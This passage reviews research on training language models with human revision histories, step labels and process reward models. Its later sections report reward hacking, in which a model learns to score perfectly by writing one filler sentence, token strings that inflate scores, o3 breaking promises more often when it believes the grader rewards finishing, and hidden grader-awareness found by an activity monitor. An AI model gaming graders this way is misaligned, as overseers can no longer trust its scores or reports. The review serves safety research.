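Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *TEC*, recorded how 46 people searched the web for answers to 58 factual questions. After each wrong answer, participants watched a replay of their own browsing, noted what had gone wrong and what they would change, and tried again. The collection has 5,370 attempts and 2,946 of these reflections. Most revision histories don't include people's reasons, but these participants were asked for them directly.

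It also records why people stopped. Participants could give up on a question after five failed attempts, and they gave a reason in each of the 268 cases where they did. A developer could use these cases as examples of when to stop.

People answered 56.6% of questions correctly on the first attempt, and the best model agent answered 58.6%. After a wrong first answer, people succeeded within five attempts 74.5% of the time, compared with 50.0% for the agent. People's later searches moved further from the original question, while the agent mostly reworded its earlier searches.

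This gap is weak evidence about current models. The paper tested only GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B, which were small and dated even when it appeared in April 2026. The 50.0% also comes from only 24 questions that the best agent got wrong at first. The questions came from a set that WebGPT, an early OpenAI system, had failed to answer. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues plan to train models on the reflections but have not yet reported doing so.

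*TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) looks at longer projects. It collects 4,465 human histories from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, and compares 430 of them, from seven competitions, with runs by two AI agents. Codex, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, keeps improving a single solution, while MLEvolve develops several branches at once.

An edit counted as a change of direction if it replaced the model type, data representation, training objective or validation method.

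| | People | Codex | MLEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that changed direction | 25% | 9% | 58% |
| Returns to an abandoned approach | 9% of eligible versions (top competitors) | One in all runs | None |

People's changes of direction tended to improve their scores over the next three steps, while MLEvolve's gains and losses cancelled out. When top competitors returned to an earlier approach, 78% of the time they ended up with a better version than the one they had left. Codex was as good as they were at recovering from falling scores, but it did so by adjusting its current solution rather than going back.

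The two agents used the same underlying model, GPT-5.4-mini, but on changes of direction they differed more from each other than either did from people. The program that controls a model can therefore shape its behaviour as much as the model's training does. The human histories also include only versions that people saved publicly, and they span weeks, while the agents' histories span twelve hours. Yan and colleagues found that the main gaps remained under stricter matching rules, but they could not recover work done outside Kaggle.

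They also used the histories without training on them, by turning the differences into a prompt of about a thousand tokens for Codex. The prompt included advice such as adding new models to a combination instead of repeatedly adjusting the weights of the old ones. Scores rose in five of the seven competitions and stayed within noise in the other two. Reminders repeated at the same intervals but without the advice didn't help. If a short prompt can transfer part of what people do, comparisons that test the benefit of training on human histories should include such a prompt as a baseline.

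### Near misses without human histories

The most direct alternative to training a model on human errors is training it on its own. In *REVES*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) have a model attempt a problem and revise its answer using feedback, such as failed tests. They keep the runs that begin with a wrong answer and end with a right one. They turn each wrong answer into two exercises, one to correct it and one to judge whether it is correct. The model trains on these exercises with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the researchers collect new errors as it improves.

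The model never learns to imitate the wrong answer, which avoids the main drawback of training on whole traces. The method works because the overall success rate with repeated attempts is

success rate = Σ ρ(z) × V(z)

where z is a situation the model faces, such as a problem with one failed attempt. ρ(z) is how often it faces that situation on average, and V(z) is the chance that its next answer is right. If a model solves 40% of problems at once and then corrects 25% of its failures with one retry, its success rate is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.55. Raising the second chance to 35% brings the total to 0.61, even if first attempts get no better.

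On LiveCodeBench, this training scored 6.5 points higher than standard reinforcement learning and 4.0 points higher than reinforcement learning on whole sequences of attempts. Liu and colleagues call the wrong answers "near misses" because they came before a success. Many may not be near-miss negatives in the stricter sense, which requires that a wrong answer differ from the right one in only a few places. If most of a model's failures pass no tests, as in *Beyond Pass Rate*, the model may produce few near misses of this stricter kind.

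The formula also helps determine when human errors are useful. A model that revises only its own work almost never encounters a typical human error, so ρ is close to zero and improving its response to that error adds almost nothing. But a coding assistant whose users paste in broken programs may encounter mostly human errors.

Another option is to plant the errors. *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called RISE. A model changes about ten tokens in a step of its own correct solution to a mathematics problem, for example by altering a number or leaving out a term. DPO then trains the model to prefer the original step. An extra term in the loss keeps the correct step from becoming less likely, a known danger when the two steps are so similar.

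| Training pairs | Accuracy on MATH, Qwen2 with 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| None | 52.2% |
| The model's own right and wrong solutions | 58.2% |
| Planted errors only | 58.1% |
| Both | 59.9% |

Planted errors were about as useful as the model's own, and combining the two worked best. The match was unusually good because the researchers chose the types of planted errors by studying the models' solutions, and those types covered about 75% of this model's mistakes. Mixing the types worked slightly better than concentrating on one, a small point in favour of varied errors, which are abundant in human histories. The gain shrank to 1.0 point for a 72-billion-parameter model, and the method did not help the larger models on a hard competition where, according to Xu and colleagues, small slips were not the cause of failure.

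Mutated programs can supply line labels too. In *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025), Ye, Zhang and colleagues had a language model change a correct program one line at a time, then ran tests. They labelled the new line correct if the program still passed and wrong if it failed. A harmless renaming would therefore be labelled correct, whereas comparing two human versions would mark it as an error.

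The results were modest. A reward model trained on these labels recognised 84% of the correct lines and 65% of the wrong ones in its test set. Reinforcement learning with this reward raised a very small coding model's first-attempt score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, from 12.5% to 13.6%, compared with 13.2% for the best method based on outcome supervision. On the other benchmark, one outcome-based method scored higher on the first attempt (20.1% against 18.7%), but Ye and colleagues' method did better when the model had many attempts.

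Mutations may also be an easily produced substitute for some human errors. Leinonen and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found mutated programs resemble students' faulty code reasonably well. But the drop in repair rates from planted to natural Lean errors suggested that skill with artificial errors may not carry over to natural ones.

None of the papers on these three methods compares its errors with an equal number of human ones. The closest evidence is Ross and colleagues' comparison of real and synthetic student traces, in which real traces were better for getting crashed programs to run. But students had written those programs, so the test favoured a model that had seen student errors. A fairer experiment would pair the same accepted programs with equal numbers of human failures, the model's own failures and mutated versions. It would then test writing new programs separately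 from checking programs written by people and by models.

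## Do the labels carry over to other fields and to alignment?

Most revision histories with clear verdicts are for code. Step labels mined from them would be much more useful if they also helped a model judge a medical argument or behave better.

Training on revision data has improved performance on new tasks in the same field, which is the easiest test of transfer. Models trained on pull requests got better at fixing issues in repositories outside their training data, and a reward model trained on experts' edits helped choose between new drafts. The only evidence that revision data helps in other fields is a set of small gains outside software after training on pull requests, and that training taught models to write patches, not to judge steps. The evidence on step labels in other fields comes from labels that developers bought or had models generate. There is hardly any direct evidence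 of transfer from skill to good conduct.

### Judging steps outside mathematics

*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested process reward models trained on mathematics, using college-level multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects. A language model wrote 16 solutions to each question, the reward model scored each step, and each solution's vote was weighted by its lowest step score. The best reward model raised accuracy over a plain majority vote by 4.80 percentage points in mathematics but only 0.71 points across the other subjects. Outside mathematics, most of the benefit was in closely related subjects such as physics (2.94 points) and chemistry (2.00), while history gained 0.20. Each subject had only about 150 questions, so the smallest gains could be noise.

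Zeng and colleagues then trained VersaPRM, a reward model for all 14 subjects, on 84,098 solutions whose steps another language model had labelled. In law, VersaPRM improved on majority voting by 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for the model trained on mathematics. The researchers checked a small sample by hand and estimated that about 75% of the solutions had correct labels. When the labelling model was given neither the reference answer nor the definitions of good and bad steps, its agreement with the researchers on solutions it had labelled correct fell from 83% to 7%.

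Finding the mistake is a harder test than choosing an answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tested their reward models on ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions in which experts marked the first wrong step. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a similar test built from 3,595 solutions in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. The table shows F1 scores on both. The general models were given only instructions and answered without extended reasoning.

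| Model | Training for judging steps | ProcessBench | LSR-Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | Human labels in mathematics (PRM800K) | 56.5 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | Filtered machine labels in mathematics | 73.5 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 72B | Filtered machine labels in mathematics | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| VersaPRM, 8B | Machine labels in 14 subjects | 51.5 | 34.1 |
| Qwen3, 8B | None | 59.3 | 34.5 |
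| GPT-5.5 | None | 72.7 | 50.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | None | 83.4 | 63.8 |

LSR-Ben is a harder test than ProcessBench, which explains part of the drop. Its solutions average 13.7 steps, almost twice as many as ProcessBench's, and Gemini's score also fell by about 20 points. But the largest reward model lost 41 points. VersaPRM lost much less. Some of its advantage in the sciences could come from familiarity, because its training questions and LSR-Ben's science questions come from the same collection, but it also did well on analogies, which come from a different source.

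Factual errors help explain the gap. When a solution relied on a false outside fact, the four best reward models missed the error 67% of the time on average, compared with 29% for the four best general models. Learning to check algebra doesn't teach a model to spot a false claim about an enzyme. VersaPRM, which was trained across subjects, still missed 70% of these errors, so that training had not supplied the knowledge needed to catch them.

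Transfer between mathematics and code looks much better. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a reward model trained on mathematics with one trained on code, using each to choose among candidate programs. Across four benchmarks and three models that wrote the programs, the mathematics-trained reward model did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, the code-trained one did better in two, and they tied in two. In one comparison, the mathematics-trained reward model picked a correct program for 86.0% of tasks and the code-trained one for 84.2%, compared with 81.1% for a single attempt.

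Both reward models started from the same 72-billion-parameter language model, which could already write code, and language models had written the code labels. The result may therefore reflect weak code labels as well as good transfer. Chen and colleagues also didn't test transfer from code to other fields, which is the direction that matters for mined labels.

Exact labels from artificial tasks transfer to some extent. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes step labels from formal planning problems, in which a program can check every action. Adding them to mathematical labels improved error detection in biology, physics, medicine and logic. On LSR-Ben, though, a model trained with such labels scored 28.8, only slightly higher than a mathematics-trained model of the same size, which scored 26.5. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, training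 on 20,000 symbolic reasoning problems raised a model's average F1 on ProcessBench from 4.1 to 19.2, which is still very low.

### Do other fields need step labels at all?

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared process and outcome reward models built in the same way. Among models that only output a score, the process version did better in mathematics, as is usual, but that advantage disappeared across 14 subjects. An outcome reward model that writes out its reasoning before judging the whole solution performed best overall, although it took about 100 times as long per solution as one that only outputs a score.

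One reason is that a process reward model has more chances to make a mistake in a long solution. Suppose it wrongly rejects each correct step with probability 0.05, independently, and rejects a solution if it rejects any step. It then accepts a correct 7-step solution with probability 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70, but a correct 14-step solution with probability 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49.

Process reward models also handle recovery from errors badly. In 15.3% of ProcessBench solutions, at least one step is wrong but the final answer is right. Both kinds of process reward model did particularly poorly on these, and larger models did worse than smaller ones. Developers usually train such models on the assumption that everything after the first error is wrong too. That assumption would be a serious problem for traces from revision histories, which are useful mainly because they show people correcting their mistakes.

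Lee and colleagues used human labels for mathematics and labels from a language model for the other subjects. Because the field and the quality of the labels changed together, the comparison doesn't prove that step labels are useless outside mathematics. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the human labels, the score-only process model got much worse, so accurate human corrections from law or medicine might do better than the language model's labels.

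However, such corrections would have to compete with an alternative that needs no step labels. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) presents a method that learns to find the first error in a solution from outcome labels alone. On solutions from many subjects, it reached an F1 of 46.0, compared with 49.5 for the same base model trained on step labels. Neither is a good checker yet, since both reported errors in about two-thirds of the error-free solutions.

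These results suggest that a checker trained on labels mined from code could help with mathematics and perhaps with formal proofs and planning, where steps follow strict rules. It would probably add little in law, medicine or history, where many errors are false facts or poor judgements. Nobody seems to have tested this, but the experiment would be simple. A developer could train one copy of a base model on mined code labels and another on the same number of labels from PRM800K, then compare both on LSR-Ben with the untrained base model and a model trained only on outcomes.

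Collecting revision histories from other fields, such as corrected medical notes or redrafted contracts, may be a better way to help in those fields. These histories would contain the right kinds of error but usually no verdict on correctness, and Zeng and colleagues' labelling model did badly without a reference answer.

### The argument for alignment

Ought's early case for judging steps was about safety, and it is tempting to extend it to revision histories. The argument has three premises:

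1. People can oversee a model more easily if they can judge its steps as well as its results.
2. A model rewarded for approved steps has less reason to reach its results by bad means.
3. Human corrections show which steps people approve of.

If all three hold, training on revision histories should make models safer as well as more capable.

An AI agent may be able to finish its task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. If the reward depends only on finishing, training will favour breaking the promise. Someone who judges each step could penalise the broken promise even though the task succeeded. This is the strongest case for process supervision, but it requires a judge who sees the step and recognises that it breaks the promise.

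People can't correct work that is beyond their understanding, so if no reader can find an error in a proof, the proof's revision history won't contain a correction. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a set of human-labelled steps by agents that use tools, showed that language models used as judges approve steps too readily and have trouble telling errors from harmless exploration, which is common in revision histories.

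Written steps also may not be the computation that produced the answer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites evidence of this from Anthropic. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was taking a grader into account in about 5% of sampled episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Someone checking only the written steps would have missed this. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward.

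More written reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model act on its values either. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), the rate at which GPT-4o's responses matched its stated values fell from 0.451 to 0.422 when it reasoned at greater length. The drop is small, though, and the model is old.

If we reward approved steps, an agent no longer gains from openly breaking a promise, but it now gains from any step that looks acceptable to the judge. Acting well and looking good to the judge are the same only while the judge is right, so which one a model learns depends on how easily it can find the judge's mistakes.

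A correction in a programming contest history shows that a program passed some tests. A correction in an essay shows that an editor preferred the new wording, and most code review comments concern the code's structure. None of this shows whether the work was honest or harmless. If a programmer fixes a crash in an app that secretly records its users' locations, the history marks the working version as better, and a model trained on it learns to make the secret tracking more reliable.

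Some corrections concern conduct. A reviewer may object that a program collects too much personal data, or an editor may remove an unfair claim about someone. A developer could look for these corrections and train on them separately, but most large collections don't label them.

### Training on edits from harmful to acceptable text

The most direct attempt to teach values through edits is *Second Thoughts are Best* (2023), by Liu, Jia and colleagues. They started with pairs of texts, one that violated a human value and one that respected it. An algorithm found the insertions, deletions and replacements that turned the first into the second. A language model then learned to produce these edits along with the final text, and reinforcement learning refined the result. The method outperformed the alternatives of the time on three sets of moral examples, and it could adapt to a new set from a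 few examples.

This shows that a model can learn to repair harmful text step by step. It is weaker evidence about revision histories, because an algorithm inferred the edits and a person may never have made them in that order. The model also only rewrote text, so the result doesn't show how it would behave as an agent that could gain from breaking a rule.

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) trained a model on revised answers to users, but the model rather than people wrote the revisions. It criticised and revised its own harmful answers according to written principles, and training on the revisions made it less harmful.

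Later research on human edits has mostly studied taste rather than values. Gao and colleagues simulated users with preferences for things like bullet points, and the translators' corrections in *StalePO* followed a company style guide. No one appears to have tested whether training on real revision histories makes a model more honest or less harmful.

### Gaming a step checker

There is now good evidence that a model can learn to get high scores from a process reward model without solving the problem. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, using only a process reward model's scores as the reward.

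With one reward model, Skywork, the score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. To find out what had improved, the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics:

| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training, then reworded | 0.472 |
| After training | 0.641 |

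The rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, so about 43% of the gain came from style. The rest can't have come mostly from correct reasoning, because nearly all the answers were still wrong.

With a Qwen reward model, the score reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The trained model had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reward model checks each step for errors, and a solution's score is its lowest step score. A solution that makes no mathematical claims has no wrong step, so it scores 1.0.

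The low accuracy should be interpreted with some caution, since a model this small would struggle with AIME problems under any reward. The experiment clearly shows that the scores stopped tracking correctness, but not how much a stronger model would have learned before that happened.

Testing a reward model in advance may not reveal the problem. Tiwari and colleagues also searched for token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. A string of 100 tokens raised the smaller Skywork model's average score on new problems from 0.305 to 0.924. The search failed against the Qwen reward model, but ordinary reinforcement learning then exploited that model more completely than the Skywork one.

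### Learning to please the grader

A model can exploit a flaw without a general tendency to seek approval. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for that tendency by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its work.

They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. For the other, the preferences were swapped. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how models behave, so the copies had no examples to imitate. Putting the same information in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might recognise it as a test.

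Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise and finishing a task. The researchers did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run without safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
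| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

For their main coding tests, Højmark and colleagues measure this sensitivity with log-odds, where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)):

gap = logit(rate if the grader wants the behaviour) − logit(rate if the grader wants the opposite)

The gap calculated from the table is 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. The belief that the grader rewards finishing therefore doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by about 68 later.

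The trend was similar for harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, where the model increasingly followed the grader's apparent preference across 14 coding evaluations. When the documents instead described a conflict between what users and OpenAI's leadership wanted, the model's choices changed little during training. In a separate experiment, training another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

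These results don't show that released models behave this way, since safety training could reduce the tendency. The researchers also didn't test a process reward model. But a model trained to score steps from human corrections would also be a grader, and grading more steps gives the model being trained more chances to learn what the grader rewards. In the promise example, grading each step helps if the grader reliably penalises the broken promise. Otherwise, a model that seeks approval has no incentive to keep it.

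### Why mined labels may be easy to exploit

Labels from revision histories contain many errors, but so do human step labels. Zeng and colleagues cite an estimate that PRM800K is only about 80% accurate. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that the pattern of errors matters more than their number. Random errors mostly slow learning, but errors that a model can trigger deliberately can stop or ruin its progress.

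Let a be the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts and r the share of right answers that it rejects. If these errors are random, the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers is

J = 1 − a − r

If a and r both equal p, J is the 1 − 2p from Plesner and colleagues' experiment, and the model still learns as long as p is below one half. Now suppose the wrongly accepted answers all contain a certain phrase, and the checker approves any answer containing it. Once the model uses the phrase every time, the checker accepts every answer, so a is 1 and r is 0. J is then zero, and the reward no longer depends on whether the answer is right.

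Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment much like this. When a faulty checker rewarded any answer containing the word "python", the model got 0.6% of arithmetic tasks right after training, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. When the word triggered the reward only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

The errors in mined labels are likely to be regular, because they come from habits that many people share. Each labelling rule could teach a model a different trick:

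| Labelling rule | Regular error | What a model could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lines are wrong | Marks down working code that people like to tidy | To write in the preferred style, whether or not the code works |
| Unchanged lines are right | Approves faults that people overlook | To make mistakes that are hard to notice |
| Lines without review comments are right | Approves whatever reviewers skim | To write code that attracts little attention |
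| A resolved comment means a fixed fault | Approves changes that only remove the complaint | To delete the code or promise a later repair |

Only the last of these has appeared in practice. Google's model for resolving review comments sometimes suggested those two changes, although it had learned from examples and not from such a reward. The others are predictions and may not hold for every model, because a model has to produce a trigger fairly often before training can reinforce it. In Zhang's Python experiments, the weak tests accepted many wrong programs, yet the models didn't learn to produce more of them. Style is more worrying, since every program has one and a model can vary it easily.

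How a developer uses the scores also affects the risk. Choosing the best of a few candidates puts much less optimization pressure on a scorer than training a model towards higher scores over thousands of updates. In the *VeriGate* experiments, which Gupta and Joshi review, using a process reward model as the main reward cut a small model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 71% to 31%. Using the reward model only when all of the small model's attempts at a problem had failed avoided this drop.

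Tiwari and colleagues recommend testing a scorer by training a model against it before relying on the scorer. This is fairly easy for mined code labels, because a developer can run the model's programs and check whether the share that pass strict tests rises with the score.
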